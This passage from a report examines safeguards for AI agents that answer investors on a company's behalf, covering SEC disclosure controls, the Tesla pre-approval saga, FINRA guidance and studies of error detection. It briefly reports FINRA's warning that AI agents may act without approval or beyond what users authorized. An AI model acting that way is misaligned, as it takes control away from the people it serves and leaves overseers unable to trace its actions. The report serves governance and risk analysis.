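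Nobody approves the live answers on that call, though. Companies have always accepted some unreviewed speech from executives, relying on training, the small number of speakers, and the fear of losing a job through carelessness. Written rules also fail when people ignore them. The finance chief of American Commercial Lines emailed analysts from home without the legal review he had been told to get, and the DraftKings post went out despite a policy requiring written approval.

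### Disclosure controls and officer certifications

Rule 13a-15 requires US issuers to maintain disclosure controls designed to ensure that they record, process and report on time what they must disclose in their SEC reports, according to eCFR's *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures*. The controls must also get that information to managers in time to decide what to disclose. Management must evaluate the controls every quarter, with the chief executive and chief financial officer taking part, and the company must publish those two officers' conclusions, as FindLaw's text of the disclosure rules shows.

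The two officers also sign certifications, which Congress introduced in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Securities Lawyer 101's *Disclosure Controls and Procedures & Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* explains that the officers must state they have reviewed the annual or quarterly report and believe it contains no material misstatements or omissions. They also vouch for the disclosure controls. Under a separate certification, an officer who willfully certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the legal requirements faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

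These duties make it harder for executives to claim they didn't know what was in a quarterly report, but they don't cover everything a company says. No officer certifies what Larkfield's agent tells an investor in a chat. The definition of disclosure controls also refers to information that belongs in SEC reports, and a revenue figure an agent invented doesn't belong there.

Chat logs can still contain facts that Larkfield may have to report, such as the $6 million cost of the agent's mistaken warranty promises. If nobody tells managers about that cost, they can't decide whether it belongs in the next quarterly report. The rule is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

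### Penalties for weak controls without fraud

A company can violate Rule 13a-15 even if nobody lied. FindLaw's *Proactive Planning Key to Effective Disclosure Controls and Procedures* notes that the SEC can act against a company for failing to maintain or review adequate procedures.

In 2021, the SEC charged the title insurer First American only over its disclosure controls. One of the company's applications had exposed more than 800 million images of documents, some showing Social Security numbers and bank details. When a journalist told the company about the exposure in May 2019, it issued a press statement and filed a Form 8-K. The executives responsible for those statements didn't know that the company's security staff had found the flaw in January and failed to fix it. First American paid $487,616 without admitting or denying the charge.

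This resembles the problem of an unread chat log, because people inside the company had the information but the executives who spoke for it didn't. A fraud claim would have been difficult for the same reasons as in version A, since the executives apparently believed what they said.

But a single mistake doesn't prove that controls are inadequate. In July 2024 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed a similar claim against the software company SolarWinds. The company had a system for rating security incidents and passing serious ones to senior managers, but staff had rated two incidents too low. Engelmayer held that such errors can happen even when the system is sound. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. Larkfield would therefore be in a better position with a sensible procedure that failed once than with no procedure.

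### Tesla and the "funding secured" posts

On August 7, 2018, Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, and added "Funding secured." In another post he wrote that only a shareholder vote remained uncertain. The SEC (2018) alleged that he hadn't discussed the price or other specific terms with any potential funder and knew that the deal depended on many other things. Tesla's shares rose more than 6% that day.

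Tesla had told investors in 2013 that it would announce material information through Musk's account and had encouraged them to read it, so selective disclosure was not the main problem. But according to the SEC, Tesla had no procedure for deciding whether his posts contained information that belonged in its filings, and no adequate way to ensure the posts were accurate and complete. Requiring Tesla to ensure accuracy seems to go further than the rule's definition, which is about getting information into reports. Because Tesla settled, no court decided whether a company must check the accuracy of every channel it tells investors to follow.

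The SEC accused only Musk of fraud. NYU's records list a Rule 10b-5 violation in his case and only a Rule 13a-15 violation in Tesla's. Each paid $20 million, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Musk had to step down as chairman for at least three years but remained chief executive. Tesla agreed to appoint two new independent directors and set up a committee of independent directors to oversee his communications. *Elon Musk and the SEC Reach a Deal* (Corbett, 2018) reported that the settlement also required Musk to "comply with mandatory procedures". These included getting approval before publishing anything in writing about Tesla that was, or reasonably could be, material.

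This arrangement relied on Musk to decide whether a post might be material before anyone else saw it, so a post that he wrongly considered harmless would never reach the reviewer. In December 2018 he told *60 Minutes* that nobody had to read his posts unless they might move the share price. When the interviewer asked how Tesla could know that without reading them all, he conceded that there might be some mistakes.

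On the evening of February 19, 2019, Musk posted that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. More than four hours later, he posted a correction saying he had meant the annual rate Tesla would reach by the end of the year, and that deliveries would be about 400,000. A Tesla lawyer assigned to review his posts noticed the first one only after it was published, then helped him write the correction. The stock market had closed before the first post, which limited the harm.

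The SEC asked a court to hold Musk in contempt. During the dispute, the SEC revealed that he had never asked for approval of a post under the new policy. His lawyers argued that the production figure was within what Tesla had already published and so wasn't material. Judge Alison Nathan told the two sides to negotiate, and in April 2019 they replaced the general test with a list of topics that needed approval, including Tesla's finances, possible mergers, and production figures that differed from its official guidance.

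Although the list was clearer, the SEC and Tesla still disagreed about which posts needed approval. The SEC complained to Tesla about a July 2019 post on how many solar roofs the company hoped to make each week, and about a post on May 1, 2020, in which Musk called the share price too high. The shares fell about 10% that day. Tesla replied that neither post had needed approval because the first was an aspiration and the second a personal opinion.

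In November 2021 Musk asked his followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla shares, and the SEC demanded records showing whether anyone had approved the post. Musk then asked a court to end the pre-approval requirement, arguing that it violated his right to free speech. The court refused, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2024.

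Meanwhile, investors who had lost money on Tesla shares had sued over the original posts. Judge Edward Chen ruled before the trial that the posts were false and that Musk had been reckless about their truth. The jury still had to decide whether the posts were material and had caused the investors' losses. On February 3, 2023, after deliberating for less than two hours, it found for Musk, Tesla and Tesla's directors.

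The verdict didn't mean that the posts were true, or that Tesla's controls had been adequate. Unlike the investors' suit, the SEC's controls charge didn't depend on whether the posts had caused any losses, so Tesla paid $20 million over posts for which a jury later found that it owed investors nothing. (Investors did receive the $40 million in penalties.)

Pre-approval failed at Tesla mainly because it relied on Musk to submit his own posts. The reviewer was also his subordinate. A company lawyer can refuse to approve a press officer's draft, but would find it much harder to stop a chief executive who can publish from his own phone and whom the board is very unlikely to dismiss. The rules about which posts needed approval were also vague, so Musk could always argue that a post was an opinion or old news.

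Musk is an unusual executive, so this doesn't show that pre-approval fails in general. Most chief executives post less and listen more to their lawyers. But volume would have been a problem even with a cooperative speaker. If an executive posts 20 times a day and a lawyer needs 15 minutes to check each post, the lawyer will spend five hours a day on them, and many replies will be out of date before they appear.

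### Which broker communications need approval first

US brokerage firms have lived with stricter rules for many years. FINRA's rules don't apply to an ordinary issuer like Larkfield, but they show what happens when a regulator requires a large industry to review its statements. FINRA Rule 2210 sets the standards for what firms tell the public, and Rule 3110 requires them to supervise their staff and correspondence. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) describes the current categories:

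| Communication | Who receives it | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | Required, from a qualified supervisor |
| Retail communication in a live online forum, or one that makes no recommendation and promotes nothing | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | Not required; the firm can supervise it like correspondence |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | Not required for every message |
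| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | Not required if the firm has suitable review procedures |

All of these communications must be fair and balanced, and none may be false or misleading. For correspondence, FINRA requires written review procedures, staff training, and surveillance to check that staff follow the procedures. A firm can therefore review a sample of emails after staff have sent them.

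The exception for live forums shows that FINRA had accepted the limits of pre-approval long before AI agents. A supervisor can approve an advertisement, but not each reply in a real-time conversation. FINRA now finds this distinction hard to apply because a post can start as fixed content and become a conversation once people reply.

### FINRA's guidance on chatbots and AI agents

FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI wrote them. In May 2024 FINRA said that a chatbot's messages could fall into any of the three main categories of communication, depending on what they contain and how many people receive them. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* suggests that a single exchange with a retail investor is probably correspondence, and that a standard answer given to more than 25 retail investors in a month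 is probably a retail communication.

This can produce odd results when a broker's chatbot recommends the same fund to everyone who asks about retirement. If 20 customers ask in a month, the firm can review the answers afterwards, but if 30 ask, a supervisor should have approved the answer before the first customer saw it. The firm can't know in advance how many will ask. And if the chatbot words each answer differently, it isn't clear whether the firm has sent one communication to 30 people or 30 separate communications.

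FINRA's annual reports have become more specific about how firms should supervise AI. *Communications with the Public*, from the 2025 report, tells firms to supervise chatbot messages and keep the chat sessions. The 2026 report adds logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version was in use and when, and having people check regularly for errors or bias, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). It also covers AI agents for the first time. FINRA warns that they may act without human approval, go beyond what the user authorized, and take a series of steps that is hard to trace. FINRA scrutinizes AI agents again in its 2027 report, according to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026).

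### What broker filings show about pre-approval

Brokers must file some of their retail communications with FINRA, whose staff check them against the rules. A qualified supervisor at the firm must approve each one first, so FINRA's findings are a rare measure of how much human review misses. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA staff reviewed 172,898 communications that firms had filed after first using them and found 10% noncompliant. Of the 4,501 that firms filed before use, 24% were noncompliant.

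New firms account for most of that difference. They have to file many of their communications in advance during their first year, and 69% of their 1,295 filings were noncompliant. The rate for the other communications filed before use was only about 6%. Experience may matter a great deal, since every firm's supervisors had the same duty to approve communications before filing them.

These figures measure noncompliance, which is broader than factual error. A communication can have every number right and still be noncompliant because it leaves out a required disclosure or presents risks and benefits unevenly. The filings come from only 593 firms and cover particular kinds of communication. Most importantly, nobody counted the drafts that supervisors corrected or rejected, so the figures show the problems that pre-approval missed but not how many it prevented.

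In July 2026 FINRA proposed letting firms decide which categories of retail communication need approval before use, instead of requiring it for nearly all of them. Firms would base the decision on factors such as how complex the product is, who prepared the text and how the firm distributes it. They would have to train staff, monitor communications they didn't approve in advance, and keep evidence that they had done so. One of FINRA's reasons is that AI can produce communications quickly and in large numbers. The comment period closed on September 11, and any change to the rule would need the SEC's approval.

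FINRA doesn't expect the change to materially weaken investor protection, because the ban on misleading statements would stay and supervisors could concentrate on the riskiest material. That is plausible, but the filing data can't confirm it because a supervisor had approved everything in the sample. The data do suggest that new firms should be slow to give up advance review.

Firms also have a practical reason to want the change. In *Comment on Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Collins supports a risk-based approach because sales staff and outside parties can now create more content than compliance departments have the staff to check. But he asks FINRA to explain how firms should carry out and document risk-based supervision.

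Reviewing messages afterwards only works if the firm has them. Arroyave argues in *Comment on Regulatory Notice 26-14* that supervision starts with capturing messages, and that FINRA underestimates how difficult this is. Recent SEC cases support this argument. Between December 2021 and 2024, the SEC fined more than 100 financial firms over $2 billion in total because employees had discussed business on personal phones and apps such as WhatsApp, where their employers kept no record. At JPMorgan's brokerage, which paid the SEC $125 million in the first large case, supervisors responsible for enforcing the policy against this had broken it themselves. An AI agent that runs only on a company's own systems has one clear advantage over a human speaker, because it can't switch to a private phone.

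### How many AI incidents appear in company filings

Disclosure controls are also supposed to alert the people who write a company's reports to important failures. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how often AI failures appear in those reports. They matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed US companies, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news stories. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

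Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, were specifically identifiable in a filing. One was the failure of Zillow's algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes, which cost about $304 million to wind down. Two involved General Motors, including one linked to a $478 million restructuring of its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. The fourth appeared in Meta's filings as a named lawsuit. For three more incidents, the company disclosed a legal consequence without clearly describing what had happened. (When the researchers reviewed those three, they moved one into the first group, which would make five.)

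Companies did write about AI risks in general terms. Filings for 278 of the incidents discussed the same kind of technology or the same kind of harm, but only 84 covered both. For example, a company might warn that chatbots can be inaccurate without mentioning that its own chatbot had given inaccurate answers.

The 1.3% could result from controls that correctly filtered out trivial incidents or from controls that let important ones go unreported, so it doesn't show that companies hid 303 incidents they should have disclosed. Chincholikar and Chawla didn't judge whether any incident was material, and many surely weren't. The database includes events that harmed someone without costing the company much, and four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the 307. The search also left out earnings calls and press releases that companies didn't file with the SEC.

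The disclosed incidents mostly involved large costs or legal proceedings, which fits the first explanation reasonably well. Filings therefore contain almost no information about the kind of failure in version A. The sample included 57 errors by generative AI, and no filing mentioned any of them, or even their legal consequences. US companies must report a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K, generally within four business days of deciding that it is material, but no similar rule covers AI incidents.

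*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used a looser test and still found big gaps. It checked whether companies had disclosed the type of risk behind each of 1,901 AI incidents, not the incident itself. For half of the incidents, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next report. Coverage was 67% for system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but 2% for harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. The study shares some data with the first, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

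## Which safeguards on AI agents' statements are workable?

The most workable safeguards limit what an AI agent can read and what it can say. Keeping unreleased figures away from the agent takes little effort and would prevent most leaks. Fixed answers on a few sensitive topics, together with a program that blocks any figure the company hasn't published, should stop most invented numbers. Having a person approve every live answer is rarely practical, because it takes too long and people miss many AI errors. Human approval still makes sense for filings, press releases and public posts, which are far less frequent and reach many readers each.

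No published study appears to have tested these safeguards on a company's own investor chatbot. The best evidence comes from related tasks, such as checking figures in company reports.

### Keeping unreleased information out of reach

Larkfield could keep its agent from revealing the true $200 million figure, as it does in version B, by giving the agent its own account with access only to a collection of published documents. *Agentic AI, corporate communication, and market integrity* (Bauer and Langenbucher, 2026) recommends separating public from confidential data in this way. Setting this up might take an engineer a few days, and investors lose nothing useful, because the agent shouldn't discuss unreleased figures anyway.

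The separation is most likely to fail through a routine mistake, such as the web team uploading the results release to the public server the night before, or an engineer connecting a new folder. To detect such mistakes, Larkfield could hide a meaningless code word in its confidential folders and have a program query the agent for it every day. If the agent ever produces the word, it can read something it shouldn't. The agent's instructions can also give away a secret. A rule such as "never discuss the takeover offer" reveals that there is an offer, and a persistent user may get the agent to repeat the rule.

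This safeguard also helps in law. A company that has separated its data carefully can more easily argue that a leak was an accident.

Professional guidance focuses on a slightly different risk, that staff will type secrets into AI tools. NIRI (2024), the US association for investor relations, issued a policy statement on AI. Pondel (2025), who helped write the statement, explains in *AI in IR* that its basic rule is that staff should never put material nonpublic information into an AI tool unless the tool is secure enough and management has approved it for that use. Orrick similarly suggested licensing a system that outsiders can't reach. This advice protects Larkfield's secrets from its supplier and from other users of the same tool. But it doesn't stop an approved, secure agent from repeating a secret to an investor, so a company that lets an agent answer the public needs a stricter rule.

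Many companies may not be following even the basic advice. In a University of Florida survey that Pondel worked on, 82% of investor relations professionals were worried about AI and disclosure, but only 25.4% of companies had provided AI training in the previous two years. The UK's Investor Relations Society has AI policy guidelines, but only members can read them.

### Answering only from published documents

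Restricting an agent to published documents improves its answers but doesn't stop it from inventing things. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested models with questions about things that didn't exist in the documents they had been given. GLM-4.6 made up answers to 10.2% of these questions in the smallest document collection. Granite-4-Tiny, a much smaller model, did so for 96.3% in a larger collection. Version A involves the same kind of question, because no published document contains first-quarter revenue.

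Agents also add unsupported details when the documents do contain the answer. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), models explored data from companies' annual reports and wrote up what they found. Depending on the model, between 0% and 7.7% of the findings included information that the data didn't support. Often the model attributed a financial change to a real event, such as an acquisition, that wasn't in the data. Such an explanation may well be true, but Larkfield hasn't checked it.

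Citations let investors check an answer, though many won't. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy, and Jake Moffatt still relied on the wrong answer. A stricter design has the agent quote a sentence from a filing, while an ordinary program checks that the sentence appears there word for word. The agent then can't invent a sentence, but it can still quote an outdated one or leave out the qualification that follows it. The main ongoing task is keeping the documents current. Somebody has to remove each old forecast as soon as Larkfield changes it.

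In law, this safeguard is good evidence of care but not a complete defense, as the Aesthetify ruling showed.

### Fixed answers on sensitive topics

A company can write answers in advance for the topics most likely to cause trouble, such as unreleased results, forecasts, mergers and executive departures. When an investor asks about the first quarter, a program recognizes the topic and, instead of letting the language model write a reply, displays a prepared one: "Larkfield will publish its first-quarter results on April 28. This assistant has no access to them."

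A lawyer could prepare 20 such answers in a few days. The answers also give investors specific notice, which is more helpful legally than a general warning about mistakes. Larkfield should use the same answers all year, because a change could hint at news.

The main weakness of this safeguard is that the program can fail to recognize the topic. If 100 investors a day ask about unreleased results and the program recognizes 99% of their questions, about one a day still reaches the language model, probably because it was phrased oddly ("are the first three months looking better than last year's?"). A broader filter would catch more of these questions but would also refuse harmless ones about last year's results.

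At least one company seems to combine these methods. According to AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, the investor relations agent that Intellistake provides for the energy company PowerBank filters out unapproved forward-looking statements and passes questions to staff when its confidence in an answer is low. The filter is sensible, but the second method works only if the agent's confidence is low when its answer is wrong, and language models often give wrong answers with high confidence.

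### What it costs to approve every answer

Suppose Larkfield's agent gives 2,000 answers a day and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. Reviewing them all takes 100 hours, more than 12 people can do in eight hours without a break. If one answer in 1,000 is materially wrong, the agent produces two such answers a day. Reviewers who catch 90% of them still miss one every five days on average.

The reviewers catch 1.8 errors a day, so each error takes about 56 hours of work to catch, which costs roughly $3,300 at $60 an hour. That would be well worth paying to catch a false revenue figure that could lead to a lawsuit, but not to catch a wrong delivery time.

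Larkfield also needs more reviewers in its busiest hours than it does on average. If 500 investors ask questions in the hour after it publishes its results, it needs 25 reviewers for that hour. With fewer, investors have to wait, and the agent offers little advantage over an email address.

Checking an answer may take more or less than three minutes. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per message. If 20 seconds is 7% of the original time, drafts cut a reply from about 4 minutes 46 seconds to 4 minutes 26 seconds. At that rate, 2,000 answers would take almost 150 hours. Checking a single figure against a table already on the screen is faster. In an experiment described below, people with some practice took about 48 seconds per figure. At that rate, 2,000 checks would take about 27 hours.

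Reviewers may also reject most AI drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors had to do more editing because such drafts contained errors and unnecessary details.

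The assumed error rate is harder to replace with a measured one. *Hunt Instead of Wait* reports that between 0% and 7.7% of findings were unsupported, depending on the model. If each answer contained one finding, the highest rate would mean 154 answers a day with unsupported information, though that information wouldn't necessarily be false or material. GPT-5 Mini's rate was 0.93%, so if about a tenth of its unsupported findings were materially wrong, the error rate would be close to one in 1,000. That tenth is a guess, and Larkfield would have to measure its own agent's error rate.

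Approval takes much less time when the company can reuse approved text. Investors ask many of the same questions, and Notified says its chatbot shows companies which ones. If 200 standard answers covered 80% of the traffic, a lawyer and an accountant could spend half an hour on each and finish in 100 hours, the same time it takes to review every answer from one day. The agent would then compose only the other 400 answers a day.

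### How well people catch AI errors

The 90% catch rate is probably too optimistic. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw a figure "according to the AI" and decided whether it was correct. (The researchers had actually written the figures themselves, copying mistakes that language models make.)

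People caught 82% of the errors in which a digit was wrong. They caught about 77% when the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category, which is an easy mistake for an investor chatbot to make. They caught only 31% when they had to apply a definition to see the problem. Bonuses for the most accurate people made no meaningful difference.

Longer documents seem harder to review. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked two second-year finance students to review 100 financial documents with planted errors. The students found 61% of the general errors, such as impossible dates, but only 44% of those that required financial reasoning. Two students are a very small sample, and an experienced accountant would surely do better.

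With two materially wrong answers a day, these rates would give the following results:

| Type of error | Share caught | Time between errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed average | 90% | 5 days |
| Wrong digit | 82% | 2.8 days |
| Right figure, wrong year or category | 77% | 2.2 days |
| Error requiring financial reasoning | 44% | 21 hours |
| Error requiring knowledge of a definition | 31% | 17 hours |

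Expertise may help, though the evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job, so results from paid online participants may exaggerate the problem. But Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, whose job includes grading. They were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it.

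Fluent writing makes review harder too. The software company Atlassian found that people reading an AI-polished proposal were 22% less likely to notice the first flaw in it, although they spent 62% more time on it.

Companies can design the review to reduce these problems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's, giving them enough time, and rechecking a sample of their approvals. At Larkfield, a reviewer could look up revenue in the filing before seeing the agent's figure. The same work recommends requiring a written reason for approvals as well as rejections. This matters because Beck and colleagues found that people let more errors through when rejecting a figure required entering the correct one. A one-click "approve" button paired with a long rejection form would encourage reviewers to approve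 figures they should reject.

In law, a real review is good evidence that the company took care, though it also gives investors a person to accuse.

### Automated checks before release

An automated check takes seconds and costs very little, and for numbers it can be more reliable than a person. The best approach doesn't rely on a language model to judge whether a figure is right. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) presents a system that takes a model's answer to a financial question and looks up the relevant values in the machine-readable data that companies file with the SEC. The system determines the right formula without using the model's answer, does the calculation, and compares its result with the model's. It accepts the answer, rejects it, or abstains if it can't find a value or a formula.

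*VeriFin* checked one model's answers to 600 questions about annual reports. It accepted 304 correct answers from the model, Qwen3-30B, and no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones.

The checker is useful in version A because it can abstain. Larkfield has filed no first-quarter revenue, so the checker would find nothing to compare with the $230 million figure, and Larkfield could block every answer on which the checker abstains. But the checker covers only numbers, so it could not check a statement by the agent that the quarter was "comfortably ahead of expectations".

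*FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes a related system for loan agreements, in which a language model translates each loan condition into a formula once and a program then applies the formula to new figures. The system caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of other models' errors. Models need this help most when a borrower has slightly exceeded its limits. A large model answered only 52.2% of questions correctly in those cases, compared with 94.6% when the borrower was comfortably within its limits. An investor who asks whether Larkfield is complying with its loan agreement would therefore be most likely to get a wrong answer when the answer matters most. However, one in eight of the system's formulas that passed every benchmark test was still wrong in other situations.

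Checking ordinary sentences requires a language model, and the company has to decide how sensitive to make it. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested models on 1,161 real scientific peer reviews, 20 of which contained invented claims. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 85% of the 20 and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the others. A specially trained model caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 22.1% of the others. At 2,000 answers a day, the first would give Larkfield about six false alarms, which a person could clear in 18 minutes, and the second about 440, which would take 22 hours. A checker that misses a tenth of errors would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time, so the second model's score doesn't prove that it catches every error.

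Automated checkers are much worse at noticing what is missing than at spotting errors in what is there. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, similarly found that AI judges checking medical notes were good at spotting added or altered facts but did little better than chance on missing ones.

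Fox and colleagues got better results by listing the facts a note should contain and checking for each one. Even then, their two methods found only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. Larkfield might do better because it could write the list itself. For example, any answer that mentions its 8% growth forecast would have to include the forecast's date and the main risks. But a list based on published documents can't include an unannounced customer cancellation.

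An AI checker may also check very little. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught 32% of defective drafts when it could look up one fact and all of them when it could look up nine. When it could choose how much to check, it almost always checked everything or nothing, depending on whether the stated error rate made checking worthwhile. Larkfield should therefore require a lookup for every figure and not tell the checker that errors are rare.

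Using several checks helps only if they fail for different reasons. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) points out that when a system retrieves the wrong passage, the model that writes the answer may repeat a falsehood and the model that judges the answer may pass it. If Larkfield's agent bases a statement on an outdated forecast and its checker relies on the same forecast, the checker will approve the statement. The checker should have its own source, ideally the company's filings.

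Larkfield should block every figure for an unpublished quarter, whether or not it is correct. If the checker also had the unreleased figures and blocked only those, an investor could ask the agent to repeat "revenue was $198 million", then $199 million, then $200 million, and learn the real figure from which one it refused.

### Sampling, logs and alerts

Reviewing a sample of answers afterward takes relatively little staff time and measures the agent's accuracy, but it doesn't protect the people the agent has already misled. Reviewing 100 of Larkfield's 2,000 daily answers would take five hours. If one answer in 1,000 were materially wrong and reviewers caught 90% of the errors in their sample, they would find one about every 11 days, and in that time the agent would give 22 materially wrong answers. Sampling is much better at detecting a sudden increase in errors. If an outdated file made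 one answer in 50 wrong, reviewers would have an 84% chance of finding at least one of those errors on the first day.

A complete log costs almost nothing to store and should include the question, the answer, the documents the agent could read and the model version. Debevoise lists poor record-keeping among the risks of AI agents, and Larkfield would need these records in any dispute over a screenshot or with its supplier. PowerBank's agent keeps its transcripts for seven years, according to AI CERTs.

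Alerts make the log useful while there is still time to act. After the agent sends an answer, a separate program could compare it with Larkfield's unreleased figures and notify the head of investor relations of any match. The investor never sees the alert, so it doesn't leak information as blocking the answer would. Someone must be available to respond, including at weekends, because the alert may start the time limit for publishing leaked information.

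### Do logs and reviews create evidence against the company?

Some lawyers will object that if a company keeps and reads records of its AI agent's answers, it gives its opponents evidence. They have a point under US law, where a fraud claim and the Regulation FD deadline can both depend on whether someone at the company read the answer.

Never reading an agent's transcripts protects an organization less than it might expect. Ignorance is a weak defense when the danger was obvious, and it is no defense to an Australian claim for misleading conduct. Records may exist anyway, because suppliers often keep logs and investors take screenshots. And if nobody reads the transcripts, the agent keeps repeating the error, so more people lose money and have reason to sue.

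The objection is strongest when a company collects warnings and doesn't act on them. If Larkfield's program sends 440 alerts a day and nobody reads them, Larkfield has created evidence of its own neglect. It would be better off with six alerts a day that somebody answers. Lawyers can direct some reviews to keep their advice confidential, but this generally doesn't protect the transcripts.

### Publishing answers, labeling the agent and stopping it

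Bauer and Langenbucher warn that personalized answers could give investors unequal access to information. Larkfield could address this by publishing the 200 approved answers, which would give everyone equal access to the useful ones and avoid most of the problems of publishing every answer. A public page of every answer might help outsiders spot some of the errors, but it would grow by 730,000 answers a year and hardly anyone would read it, so it probably wouldn't count as telling the market. It would also turn each private error into a public misstatement, which makes a class action easier, and it could expose investors' personal details.

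Labeling the speaker as an AI costs nothing, and EU law requires it unless it is obvious that the speaker is an AI. A label stops people from thinking they are talking to an executive, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. It would be more useful if it also gave the date of the agent's latest document, because an investor could then see that the agent has no information about the current quarter.

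Being able to switch off the agent limits the damage when all the other safeguards have failed. Suppose a fault makes one answer in 50 wrong, so that the agent misleads 40 people a day. If Larkfield switches it off after an hour, it will have misled one or two people, compared with 120 after three days. Someone on duty must be able to switch it off without waiting for the supplier.

Correcting the record is harder when users are anonymous. Larkfield could let them leave an email address for corrections, but not everyone will, so a serious error may still need a public announcement.

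### The three versions with the strongest combination

In the strongest practical combination for Larkfield's investor page, the agent reads only published documents and gives fixed answers on sensitive topics. A program blocks any figure it can't match to a filing or press release. Larkfield also keeps full logs, assigns staff to respond to alerts, reviews a daily sample and can stop the agent at any time. Reviewing the sample and handling false alarms would take a little over five hours a day, compared with 100 hours for full review.

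In version B, the investor asks about the quarter and gets the fixed answer. If the program doesn't recognize the question, the agent still has no access to the $200 million figure. The figure could leak only if someone had connected the wrong folder, and even then the block on unpublished figures would probably stop it.

In version A, three things have to go wrong before the investor reads that revenue was $230 million. Suppose the topic filter misses 1% of such questions, the model then invents an answer 10.2% of the time, as GLM-4.6 did, and the figure check misses 5% of the invented answers. The chance of all three is about one in 20,000. With 100 such questions a day, this would happen about once every 200 days, compared with about ten times a day without the safeguards. The real rate could well be higher, because an oddly worded question might get past more than one safeguard. The figure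 check would also miss vague praise such as "a very strong quarter".

In version C, the agent gives Larkfield's published forecast with its warnings, or says there isn't one. If the filter misses the question, the program blocks the 12% growth figure because it matches no published document. US law would probably have protected Larkfield over this forecast anyway, but Australian law wouldn't.

This combination requires less human involvement than some lawyers think necessary. *Corporate Communication, Agentic AI, and Prompt Injections* concludes that using AI agents for corporate communication will rarely be lawful without "intense human oversight". If that means a person must approve each answer, it would rule out most live agents. Bauer and Langenbucher would require human oversight only for market-sensitive communications, which is more realistic. Larkfield could meet that requirement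 by having people write the fixed answers and barring the agent from improvising on those topics.

### Which safeguards to choose first

| Type of communication | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Least useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted filings and press releases | Approval by a person who looks up the figures independently | Automated check of every figure | Record of drafts and changes | Sampling after release |
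| Script read by a cloned voice | Approval of the script | Listening to the recording before the event | AI label at the start | Sampling afterward |
| Live answers to investors | No access to unreleased information | Fixed answers on sensitive topics | Automated block on unpublished figures | Approval of every answer |
| Live answers to customers | Answers quoted from current policies | Logs, with power to stop the agent and correct errors | Daily sample | Approval of every answer |
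| Public posts by an agent | Approval of each post, which turns the agent into a drafting tool | No access to unreleased information | Automated check of every figure | AI label alone |
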